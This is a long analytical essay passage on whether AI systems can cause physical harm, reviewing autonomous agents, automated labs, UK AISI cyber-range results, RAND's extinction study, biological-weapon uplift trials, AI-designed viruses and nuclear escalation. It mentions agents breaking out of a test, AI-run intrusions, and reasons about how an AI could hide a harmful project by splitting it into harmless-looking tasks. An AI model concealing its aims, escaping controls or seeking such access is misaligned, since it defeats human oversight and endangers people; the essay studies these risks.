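In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents bought and sold belongings on behalf of employees in the company's chat system. Once trading had started, nobody intervened, and the agents didn't ask the employees to approve deals. Anthropic ran four versions of the market, and in one of them the employees exchanged the goods. The agents could therefore make real deals on their own, although the employees had agreed to this in advance and still had to hand over the goods.

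These models are several generations old, and a current one would probably be a better shopkeeper, but it would still need somebody's authority. A supplier wants a customer who can pay and whom it can take to court, and a bank wants to know who owns the account. Claudius got its authority from Anthropic, and in Ma and Narayanan's thought experiment, the cooperative human handles the identity checks. A system with no sponsor would have to use somebody else's identity or find sellers who don't ask for one, and neither experiment tested either approach.

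### Robots and automated laboratories

Machines can replace some of the human helpers. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (February 2026) describes how the company connected GPT-5 to a laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Massachusetts. Robots there carry out instructions sent over the internet. The goal was to lower the cost of making proteins without living cells.

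GPT-5 designed a batch of experiments and sent them to the laboratory, where machines moved the liquids, kept the mixtures at the right temperature and measured how brightly the product glowed. GPT-5 then interpreted the results and designed the next batch. R&D World reports that the system ran 36,000 experiments this way in six months. According to *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, the cost per gram of protein fell to $422, 40% less than with the previous best method, and each litre of mixture yielded 27% more protein.

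Here a system without a body did real physical work and produced a useful result. This also partly answers the worry about slow experiments, because the laboratory ran many tests in parallel, while Luuk's simulated agents had to run theirs one at a time. But people had chosen the problem, built the laboratory and connected the model to it, and during the project they still had to handle the reagents and oversee changes to the protocol. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the limitations significant. The work covered a single glowing protein, which is a standard benchmark in the field and unusually easy to measure, and the experiments were all similar.

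Earlier systems had similar limits. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI that acts outside a chat window, describes Coscientist, which combined GPT-4 with document search, code and laboratory equipment. Its developers tried it on six tasks, including improving a common type of chemical reaction, and called it semi-autonomous. The survey concludes that such systems can run parts of the design, make and test cycle with a particular set of equipment, but are far from being general scientists that work unattended. It also cites a 2025 study in which models that answered questions about a field well were not reliably competent in the laboratory. A highly automated laboratory may be able to make only a few kinds of movement, while a more dexterous one may be hard to connect to an AI.

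Automated laboratories let a system do physical tasks that somebody has already set them up to do. The system can easily order another experiment of the same kind, but a new kind may need new equipment and a technician to install it.

Robots that move around would be more flexible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on an exercise about a "robot insurgency" at RAND, an American research organisation. In the scenario, an AI controls robots, drones, and the systems that run water and power supplies. The participants wanted quick analysis of the AI's actions, tougher infrastructure and a detailed response plan to be in place before such a crisis. Planners can learn from an exercise like this, but it assumes that the AI has already taken control, so it is no evidence that an AI could do so.

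### Harm through computers alone

A system without a body can do digital harm with only a network connection and a target worth attacking. In July 2026, the security company Check Point Research said it had recorded several cases over the previous year in which AI carried out attacks autonomously. In one that Lee describes, an attacker gave tasks to two AI systems, from Anthropic and OpenAI, and left them to work out the steps. The attack targeted nine Mexican government agencies and compromised about 400 million tax, patient, electoral and other records between December 2025 and February 2026. This was misuse, because a person chose the victims, but that person did hardly any physical work.

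The strongest evidence on what a model can do without a person's help comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on December 1, 2026, describes AISI's hardest simulated network so far, which belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with a security firm's help, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, this one had no weakness planted for the models to find. Each model had a connection to the network but no login details, and its only objective was to gain administrative control of the research systems.

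Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the number of runs and the typical cost:

| OpenAI model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | none | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". A model had first beaten AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company only in April.

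GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 straight successes are unlikely to be luck. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 12 straight successes is p¹², which falls below 5% when p is less than about 0.78. So the model would probably succeed against this network at least three times in four. But all 12 runs were on the same network, so they provide little evidence about how it would do on another.

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results don't reflect what an ordinary customer could do. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists other caveats. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, was watching for intruders. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent updates. A mistake in the set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.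 The network was also small, with no cloud services and no real users.

The lack of a security team is probably the most important of these differences for a system acting alone. The median run took more than 15 hours, and in a real company somebody might have noticed and stopped it. Some of the other differences could make real companies easier to attack, because they have forgotten old machines and employees who click on malicious links. AISI also thought better supporting software, bigger budgets or human guidance could improve the models' results.

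Ability has limits even in this field. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on real software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top category, "Elite". This was still a large improvement on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved between 14% and 17% in each of the first three categories.

Lacking a body would hardly limit an AI's ability to do this kind of harm. A company can lose its records, its money or its ability to trade without anyone touching a physical object. A successful intruder may also gain funds, accounts and control of connected equipment, which are useful elsewhere. It is much less certain that an AI could use these to gain lasting control of physical systems, and AISI didn't test this.

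### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in May 2025, is the most direct study of what an AI would need in order to cause the worst possible physical harm. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project, explains it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and all three began as sceptics. They tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread.

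They set the bar very high. The collapse of society didn't count, and neither did a catastrophe that left a few thousand survivors, who might eventually revive the species. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive and so would fall short. The team also ignored whether an AI would want to kill everyone, and asked only whether it could succeed if it tried. They examined three threats that people already worry about:

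- Nuclear war would be cataclysmic but would probably leave survivors, even if an AI could launch every warhead in the world.
- A pandemic was a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too.
- Climate change caused by carbon dioxide would not be enough, because people could move, even to the poles. Much stronger greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, but an AI would have to arrange their production on an industrial scale without international monitors stopping it.

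So the hypothesis did not survive intact. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about, though not impossible, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need four things to succeed:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
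- the ability to carry on without people, since it would still have work to do after society had begun to collapse

The team thought the system would fail if it lacked any one of these. Persuasion and concealment would take plenty of intelligence, though intelligence isn't itself on the list. The second item is access, and the third is largely a way to get more access. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail, and that showing AI can cause serious harm isn't enough.

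The study is more useful as a list of requirements than as a measure of safety. Three researchers looked at three known threats, so they could easily have missed one that depends on technology nobody has invented, which is often what people who fear superintelligence have in mind. The AI would also need to carry on without people because the outcome studied was extinction. An attack that killed a million people might be over in a week, and the attacker wouldn't need to keep factories running afterwards. The Sociable reports that RAND thought AI could still cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to and gave it enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

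### How much of the objection survives

An AI system's lack of a body matters little when a person directs it, because the person has a body, and usually a bank account and a legal identity too. The person may still lack the skill, materials or time to do what the system suggests. That is a serious obstacle for a lone novice attempting difficult laboratory work, a much smaller one for a government with its own scientists, and none for a hacker whose whole plan can run on a computer.

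The objection is stronger against a system acting alone, at least when the harm is physical. In the shop and the laboratory, people had set up the equipment, supplied the money and wanted the project to work. No documented case involves an AI obtaining a laboratory or a workforce against the wishes of the people in charge. The nearest examples are digital, such as the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test in July 2026.

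A system acting alone would also need secrecy, which gets harder to keep as the number of helpers grows. Suppose a project needs n people, and each has the same independent chance q of realising that something is wrong and reporting it. The chance that nobody does is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 5%, a project with 20 helpers stays secret about 36% of the time, and one with 100 helpers less than 1% of the time. These figures are invented. A clever system could lower q by splitting the work into pieces that look harmless, like GPT-4's request to the TaskRabbit worker. If that reduced q to 1%, a project with 100 helpers would stay secret about 37% of the time.

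This protection depends on how many people the work still needs. Suppose a laboratory with 20 technicians, each with a 5% chance of raising the alarm, replaces 18 of them with robots. The chance that somebody raises the alarm falls from about 64% to about 10%, unless the laboratory finds another way to check its orders.

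## How much does AI help someone who wants to make a biological weapon?

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do at a task with an AI than with other resources, such as the internet. A chatbot that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already has the textbook. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models have more knowledge of hazardous biology, but this is weak evidence of uplift, because much of the same biology is in libraries. To measure uplift, researchers have to compare what people can do with an AI to what similar people can do with the same resources but no AI. It also helps to know what has stopped people from making biological weapons in the past, because a chatbot can help only with obstacles that advice can overcome.

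### Why programmes with money and scientists failed

In the early 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money, its own laboratories and members with science degrees. It tried several times to attack people with biological agents and, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody that way. Iraq's government had more resources, but produced only crude biological weapons before the Gulf War of 1991. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in the largest biological weapons programme in history. Even so, when it gave a new plant in Kazakhstan detailed instructions and experienced staff from older facilities, the plant needed several years to make a weapon that those facilities could already make.

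Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the biodefence scholar who doubted the practical value of the drug-discovery exercise, compares state and terrorist programmes in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). A large part of her explanation is tacit knowledge, which is practical skill, such as riding a bicycle, that people learn by doing and can't fully convey in writing. The sociologist Harry Collins documented it in the 1970s by following British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None managed it from published articles alone, and the ones that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one.

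The rest of her explanation is about management. Laboratory skill often belongs to a team rather than to one person, and it is lost when the team breaks up. It also spreads through conversation, which a secret programme has to restrict. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) notes that the Soviet organisation Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. This kept the programme's purpose secret, but people who don't know what a project is for can't easily help each other with it.

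This history shows that the need for tacit knowledge slows a programme down but doesn't always stop it, since both the Soviet Union and the United States eventually built biological weapons. The Kazakh plant already had instructions, so an AI model that only supplied more of them would not have helped it much. But a model that can look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong is a little like the experienced colleague that Collins's laboratories needed, though experiments are needed to find out how much like one it is.

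### Tests on paper

The first careful studies tested planning and knowledge, and found that AI helped little. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND had small teams play the part of attackers for up to seven weeks. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Experts judged how workable the teams' written plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the groups. The plans in both groups had serious flaws. The main comparison included only about a dozen teams, so the study could have missed anything short of a large effect.

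OpenAI ran a bigger test in the same month, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Graders marked their written answers out of 10. The average mark for accuracy was higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 among the experts and 0.25 among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, and each comparison had only 25 people in each group. The experts' larger gain may have been due to chance, but it was an early hint that people who already know a subject might benefit more from an AI adviser.

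Both studies are out of date because they tested models from 2023. By the spring of 2025, the best models outperformed specialists on a much harder exam. The Virology Capabilities Test, by Jasper Götting and colleagues, has 322 questions about problems in virology laboratories, chosen because their answers are hard to find online. Virologists who answered questions in their own specialities, with the internet but no AI, averaged about 22%. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. That was better than 94% of the virologists, as Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*.

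The experts' low score has a lot to do with the format. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every true one and no false ones. If a question has seven statements, and someone has an independent chance p of judging each one correctly, the chance of a fully correct answer is p⁷. A score of 22% then implies a p of about 0.81, and 44% implies about 0.89. On these assumptions, the virologists were wrong about roughly one statement in five and o3 about one in nine. o3's advantage is real but smaller than the doubled score suggests. The test also has no group of people using the AI, so it measures what a model knows and can't show how much a person would gain from it.

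Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic measured how much the model helped novices plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants had up to two days to write a plan. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use a version of the model without its safeguards. The plans scored about 25% on average without the model and about 63% with it, a ratio of roughly 2.5. Each group had only eight to ten people, and the margin of error on each average was about 13 percentage points, so the true ratio could have been much higher or lower.

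This result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, under a standard it calls AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model was dangerous enough to require them, as it had for every earlier model. The decision did not establish that Opus 4 could help a novice build a weapon, though people sometimes cite it as if it did.

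Zhang and colleagues then ran a larger study, done on computers and published in February 2026. They used eight sets of biology problems, some with written answers and some that required programming, and gave participants up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy did the written problems, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47, with scientific backgrounds and some programming experience, mostly did one coding problem each, either with or without AI. People with AI could use several leading models and compare the models' answers.

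Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using only the internet had answered four of the eight question sets, and novices with AI beat them on three of those four. The comparison is a bit unfair to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting the information they wanted.

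The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. The novices evidently ignored good advice, asked the wrong questions or steered the models away from correct answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the novices didn't get the most out of the AI, so more practised users might have gained more. But everyone knew which condition they were in, which may have affected how hard they tried, and a few participants found some of the published questions online. The results for the written problems also come from only ten people.

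### A test at the bench

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, studied this question in a real laboratory, in a trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The group recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 access to the internet alone. The companies' safety filters were switched off.

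The participants had eight weeks to work on five tasks that together represent the process of producing a virus, using a harmless stand-in. They could come in for four hours a day, five days a week. They worked alone, and their only lessons were safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI. The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people would complete all three core tasks. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

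| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| What the researchers had assumed when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What experts and skilled forecasters had predicted | 27% | 12% |
| Completed the easiest core task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among people who attended regularly | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, but nine successes in total are too few to support a firm conclusion. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 14 completions in one group and 31 in the other. They calculate that with so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting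 a doubling of the odds.

The researchers got a more sensitive estimate by combining the results of all five tasks in one statistical model, though they decided to do this only after the trial. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% chance that the effect was positive. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that the researchers tracked. AI probably helped people start the tasks and get further in them without helping many to finish.

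The trial both supports and challenges Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view. Almost everyone failed, including people with the world's best chatbots, a fully equipped laboratory and 156 hours to practise. But more than half of the people with only the internet managed the easiest core task, which specialists had expected to depend heavily on learning from a mentor. Some tacit knowledge therefore seems easier to pick up alone than specialists thought.

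Hong and colleagues left out some of the obstacles that a real attacker would face. Participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. But the eight-week limit made the trial harder than a real attempt, because a determined person could keep trying for longer. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

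### Why the written scores and the laboratory results differ

A fourfold improvement on written tests and an uncertain 1.4-fold improvement in the laboratory can both be right, because experts write the questions in most biology exams, using the correct terms and including the relevant facts. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, work out what to ask, and judge whether the answer makes sense. On one of Active Site's harder tasks, the models often got specifics wrong, and the participants had little basis for spotting the errors.

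Between the second and eighth weeks, participants in the AI group became less confident that the models were helping, while those without AI became more convinced that the models would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. A video can show how an experienced person's hands move, which is hard to describe in text. Participants who used AI more did no better on the easiest core task than those who used it less, and 40% of the AI group never gave a model a photo of their work.

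A formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law helps explain how a large improvement in one part of a job can shrink to a small one overall. If a share s of the work is the kind that AI speeds up, and AI makes that part u times faster, the whole job gets faster by

1 / ((1 − s) + s/u).

If s is 0.3 and u is 4, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.7 + 0.075), or about 1.3. Even if AI did its part instantly, the speed-up would be only about 1.4, because the other 70% would take as long as before. These values are invented, and the two studies measured accuracy and completion rather than speed. By this formula, though, a more capable chatbot mainly raises u, which soon stops making much difference. The developments to watch are probably those that would raise s, such as automated laboratories or a system that watches through a camera and corrects people as they work. If s were 0.9 and u were still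 4, the job would get about three times faster.

Trials of this kind go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. Two new models came out while the participants were in the laboratory, and by December 2026 all three companies had far more capable models. People have also become more used to working with AI. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the results as an estimate of the worst that a leading model could do.

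Anthropic's assessments changed over the same period. In September 2026, it wrote that tests had clearly shown its 2025 models, including Opus 4, to be well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It said the evidence for its current models was no longer certain, so it couldn't give the same assurance. Its worry in May 2025 had instead been about novices, who lack basic knowledge and whom a model can therefore help long before it can help a professional.

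### Viruses designed by AI

The studies so far tested chatbots that advise people. Specialised biological models can propose designs themselves. The best-known example is the Stanford-led work on bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. The team published it in Science in August 2026, almost a year after a first version appeared online. They built 285 of the AI's designs in the laboratory, and 16 worked. Scientific American reports that the viruses can kill bacteria that antibiotics no longer kill, so the research may eventually be useful in medicine.

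Brian Hie, one of the scientists, said the team had wanted the model to write the entire genome, and that "we didn't add anything". That describes how the sequences were written, but people did a lot of other work. In a comment on Schneier's *AI Is Learning to Write Genetic Code* (2026), a reader named Andrew Burday argued that narrowing a huge number of candidates down to 285 must have taken considerable human effort, and that it isn't obvious the same scientists would have needed more effort to get 16 viruses without AI. Burday also admitted that someone who wants to cause harm needs only one success.

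Sources also disagree about how new the viruses were. *AI creates 16 new viruses from scratch, showing promise and drawing warnings* (McPhillips, 2026) describes them as "different from any known natural viruses". *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026), a December 3 post by a blogger with some academic background in bacteriophages, answers "not really". The post compares the experiment to showing a language model many copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, giving it the first line, and then announcing that it can write poetry when it produces something about an albatross.

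The critique is a fair correction to headlines about viruses made from scratch. A sequence can differ from every known virus and still be a variation on one of them. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that AI can invent a virus unlike anything in nature, but better evidence that it can produce working variations on a virus scientists already understand very well, at least when the host is a bacterium in a dish.

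People can disagree about how novel this work is and still want scientists to be cautious with it. eukaryote also thinks scientists should stop this line of work while they are ahead. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham who studies biosecurity, told Scientific American that future models might produce sequences that have never evolved, and that researchers should be "very cautious" about extending the work to viruses that infect more complex life.

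### The argument about superviruses

Three weeks after the Science paper, the economics writer Noah Smith published *Here's how we're all going to die* (2026), which includes a scenario set in 2029. An angry teenager asks a model without safeguards to destroy humanity. The model designs 100 viruses and finds a laboratory to make them, and five work well enough to end civilisation. Smith gave what he called off-the-top-of-his-head estimates of about 10% for the chance that AI-enabled bioterrorism brings down civilisation and about 30% for the chance that it causes world-changing destruction.

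Smith's scenario is harder to dismiss than it may seem, because the teenager has someone else do the laboratory work, whereas the Active Site trial tested whether novices could do it themselves. For the teenager to succeed, a supplier has to agree to make the viruses, and the designs have to work without anyone testing them first.

Smith assumes that about 5% of designs succeed, close to the Stanford team's rate of 5.6%. But the Stanford viruses only had to infect a bacterium that their natural relatives already infect. Smith's would have to do things that no known virus does, in billions of people, on the first attempt. No experiment has yet measured how often such designs succeed.

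Smith is more convincing when he answers the common objection that if AI can design a virus, it can design a vaccine too. He says the attacker has a head start, because nobody begins making the vaccine until people are already ill, and that countries took months to distribute Covid vaccines even after they knew how to make them. Faster design would shorten only part of that delay, just as a faster chatbot shortens only part of a laboratory project.

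In *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*, Belshaw quotes a sharp reply from Claus Wilke, a biologist who has designed viruses on a computer and builds AI tools for protein design. Wilke accepts that someone may eventually do some harm with an AI-designed agent, perhaps killing hundreds or a few thousand people. But he is "quite confident" that an attack that kills millions is not a worry for at least a few decades.

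Wilke's reasons are that viruses generally face trade-offs between how deadly they are and how easily they spread, and that nobody has done the basic science needed to get around those trade-offs. He argues that an AI couldn't work out how without long and expensive experiments, and he calls the belief that it could religion rather than science. He also doubts that a designed virus could do more damage than Covid did.

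The trade-off seen in natural viruses is good evidence about what evolution tends to produce, but it isn't a law of physics, and a biologist would have to show why no design could escape it. The argument about missing science is stronger because, as Luuk and DeBardeleben argue, even a system that reasons brilliantly has to wait for facts that nobody has measured. Nielsen would reply that some of those facts may already be scattered through research on gene therapy and harmless viruses, but Smith's teenager still has no way to fill the remaining gaps.

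Wilke's conclusion depends on how fast the science moves, and "a few decades" is a forecast about research at a time when AI is changing how research is done. The conclusion also allows for very bad outcomes. Covid killed many millions of people, so a designed virus within Wilke's limit could still cause one of the worst disasters in modern history without threatening civilisation.

On October 7, 2026, Jason Kaelber took a position between the two in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*. He works on bioengineering with AI and on how natural viruses jump between species. Kaelber (2026) thinks that fear of an invented supervirus encourages unrealistic and destabilising policies, and that biologists such as Wilke encourage complacency. In his view, AI tools already do some design tasks better than experts and let moderately skilled people change the properties of existing viruses. But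 he thinks the tools can't invent a new virus from nothing, and that nobody can make a virus without materials from the biological supply chain.

Kaelber's main evidence comes from the related task of designing proteins that attach to a chosen target. In 2022, a team had to test about 1,000 designs on average to find one that worked. In 2025, it had to test about two, which a small group can afford. Kaelber therefore expects the number of people and the amount of money needed to alter a virus to keep falling.

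A single protein is much simpler than a whole virus, as the Stanford team's result of one in 18 suggests. A protein that sticks to its target in a test may also do nothing useful in a living body. But Kaelber's argument doesn't depend on AI being good at inventing viruses, so the December critique of the bacteriophages doesn't weaken it. He concludes that the near-term danger resembles natural pandemics and older kinds of weapons research, and that the best defence is the ability to stop outbreaks of known viruses. Wilke recommends much the same, including surveillance, vaccination and cleaner indoor air. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) also wants several layers of defence in place before anyone demonstrates an AI-enabled weapon.

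Kaelber's argument seems the strongest for the next few years. He also points out that the key tools for this kind of biological design aren't chatbots, so most of the uplift trials tested a different technology from the one that worries him. No comparable trial has measured what moderately skilled people can do with specialised design tools. Such a trial would test his position better than anything published so far.

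### What Anthropic found its users doing

Two days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic published the report that describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Two cases involved work that could make viruses more dangerous, one involved a grant application about another group of viruses, and two involved toxins. The users had hidden their locations because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude where they were. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries, institutions and biological agents.

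The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm, but some details worried the company. A military institute was to carry out one of the projects, and in another case the researcher asked Claude to keep descriptions of the agents vague in official progress reports.

Claude's contribution varied. In one of the virus cases, safeguards had confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic judged their help limited and mostly clerical. In the grant case, a much stronger model, Opus 5, drafted the whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the plan for the experiments. Anthropic's safeguards didn't block the request, which was about weakening a virus. They also did little to impede the work on toxins, because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop professional research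 on new compounds.

Anthropic also looked at 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it regards as adversarial, and counted about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for dual use. CNN's article, McPhillips, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, makes the figure sound worse by describing all 35 as potentially concerning. It also quotes Anthropic's statement that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, but Anthropic was writing about hacking, where the evidence for that claim is much better than in biology.

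Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who read the report before its release, called the cases "chilling examples" of state-sponsored work, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic concluded more narrowly that the cases were evidence of significant dual-use research by states that concern it, not of an imminent threat to which Claude was contributing. Anthropic sells Claude and chose which cases to publish, so outsiders can't tell how typical they are. None of the five cases comes close to showing that AI helped anyone produce a weapon.

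### Help for novices, experts and states

Almost all the trials are about novices, but the disclosures are about professionals with institutions behind them. The difference is important, because a large uplift for people who were bound to fail may matter less than a small one for people who were likely to succeed. If n people try to do something, each has a chance p of succeeding without AI, and AI multiplies that chance by u, the expected number of extra successes is

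n × p × (u − 1).

A smaller relative improvement can produce more extra successes if the people receiving it are already capable, as some invented figures show. If 1,000 novices each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a biological weapon, an AI that makes them four times as likely to succeed adds 0.3 expected successes. If five government programmes each have a 50% chance, an AI that raises it by a fifth, to 60%, adds 0.5. However, a successful weapons programme does not necessarily lead to an attack. States have to consider treaties, enemies and their own populations, while a terrorist group may not care about any of them.

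The evidence suggests that the models of mid-2025 helped novices a great deal with knowledge and planning, and probably a little with laboratory work. Even with this help, and with equipment and materials provided, most novices could not finish the laboratory work. Newer models very likely help more with knowledge and planning, but whether they help more with laboratory work is unknown. Averages can also mislead here, because a large number of users may include a few capable exceptions. In Active Site's trial, nine people with hardly any experience completed the core tasks.

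Experts may gain more than novices from the same model. They know what to ask, they can recognise a wrong answer, and they already have the hands-on skill that a chatbot can't give them. Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason trained scientists have worked productively with AI while the novices in their study struggled. Experts also have less to learn, so a model is more likely to speed up their work than to give them new abilities, at least until models know things that the expert's whole field doesn't. A small group with one good biologist might use a model in place of some of the colleagues it would otherwise have to recruit, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history suggests that the group would still have trouble working as a team in secret.

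States have the laboratories, materials and staff that novices lack, and they can run experiments for years, so they need AI least to get started and are best able to use it. With enough time and money, they could also fill the gaps in basic science that Wilke's argument relies on. In Anthropic's cases, the scientists used Claude mostly to write, analyse data and plan, as scientists everywhere do. If a weapons programme saved a few months this way, the gain would be real but very hard to see from outside.

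## Could AI start a war or make one worse?

Starting a war, unlike releasing a new pathogen, requires no new technology. Nine states already have nuclear weapons, many more have armies, and the people who command them can decide to start a war. An AI could help cause one without a laboratory or control of any weapons, by changing what a few leaders believe or leaving them less time to think. This could happen even if neither the system nor its users were trying to start one.

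The system could therefore be much less capable than one that designs a virus. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that current systems could trigger a nuclear war. These systems could amplify leaders' blind spots, speed up escalation (steps that make a conflict more violent or dangerous), and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. But a person still has to give the order, and most leaders have strong reasons not to.

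### Bad advice and too little time

A president in a crisis may ask a language model what the other side will do next, and the model may answer confidently even if nobody can know. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) worry that officials who can't absorb all the information they need will come to follow a system's suggestions with little thought, which would in effect put the system in charge.

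The AI Frontiers commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that political leaders rarely lack confidence in their own judgement, and that if they wouldn't let an AI pick a Supreme Court judge, they would hardly let it decide on a nuclear strike. This is a good argument that leaders won't openly defer to AI, but they could still follow an AI's judgement without knowing it if analysts had used one to summarise the intelligence or draw up the options.

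Bad advice is harder to catch when leaders have little time to decide. According to AI Frontiers, they have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify a nuclear attack and choose a response. Boost-glide missiles, which manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could cut that to under 10 minutes. AI helps to steer these missiles, but most of the time is lost because defenders detect them late. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first few days and later dropped them, which they would have had no chance to do in eight minutes.

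AI could also give leaders more time. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that AI can recognise patterns in early-warning data faster than people can, but might also report an attack that isn't happening. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

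Real attacks are so rare that even a very accurate system would mostly raise false alarms. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. The system detects 99% of attacks, but it also raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. When the alarm sounds, the probability that the attack is real is

(0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001),

or about 1%. An AI that made false alarms ten times rarer would raise this to about 9%, so roughly ten alarms in eleven would still be false. The better system could even be more dangerous, if officers trusted it enough to stop questioning it.

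Somebody might also fake evidence of an attack. AI Frontiers reports that fabricated images and videos have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and that the Chinese military has practised distorting what an enemy's AI perceives. A convincing video of a bombed city could push a government towards retaliation, especially if its citizens had seen it too. A nuclear attack would be harder to fake because radar and satellites would also have to show it. An intruder in a warning network might be able to fake those readings, but AISI's tests of digital intrusion didn't include such a network.

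AI mostly adds speed to a war that has already begun. During the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, American and Israeli forces used AI to track possible targets and sort them for strikes, and American forces hit more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. Iran used AI to help aim at tankers and helicopters. AI Frontiers found no evidence linking AI to the decision to go to war.

### Deterrence and the fear of falling behind

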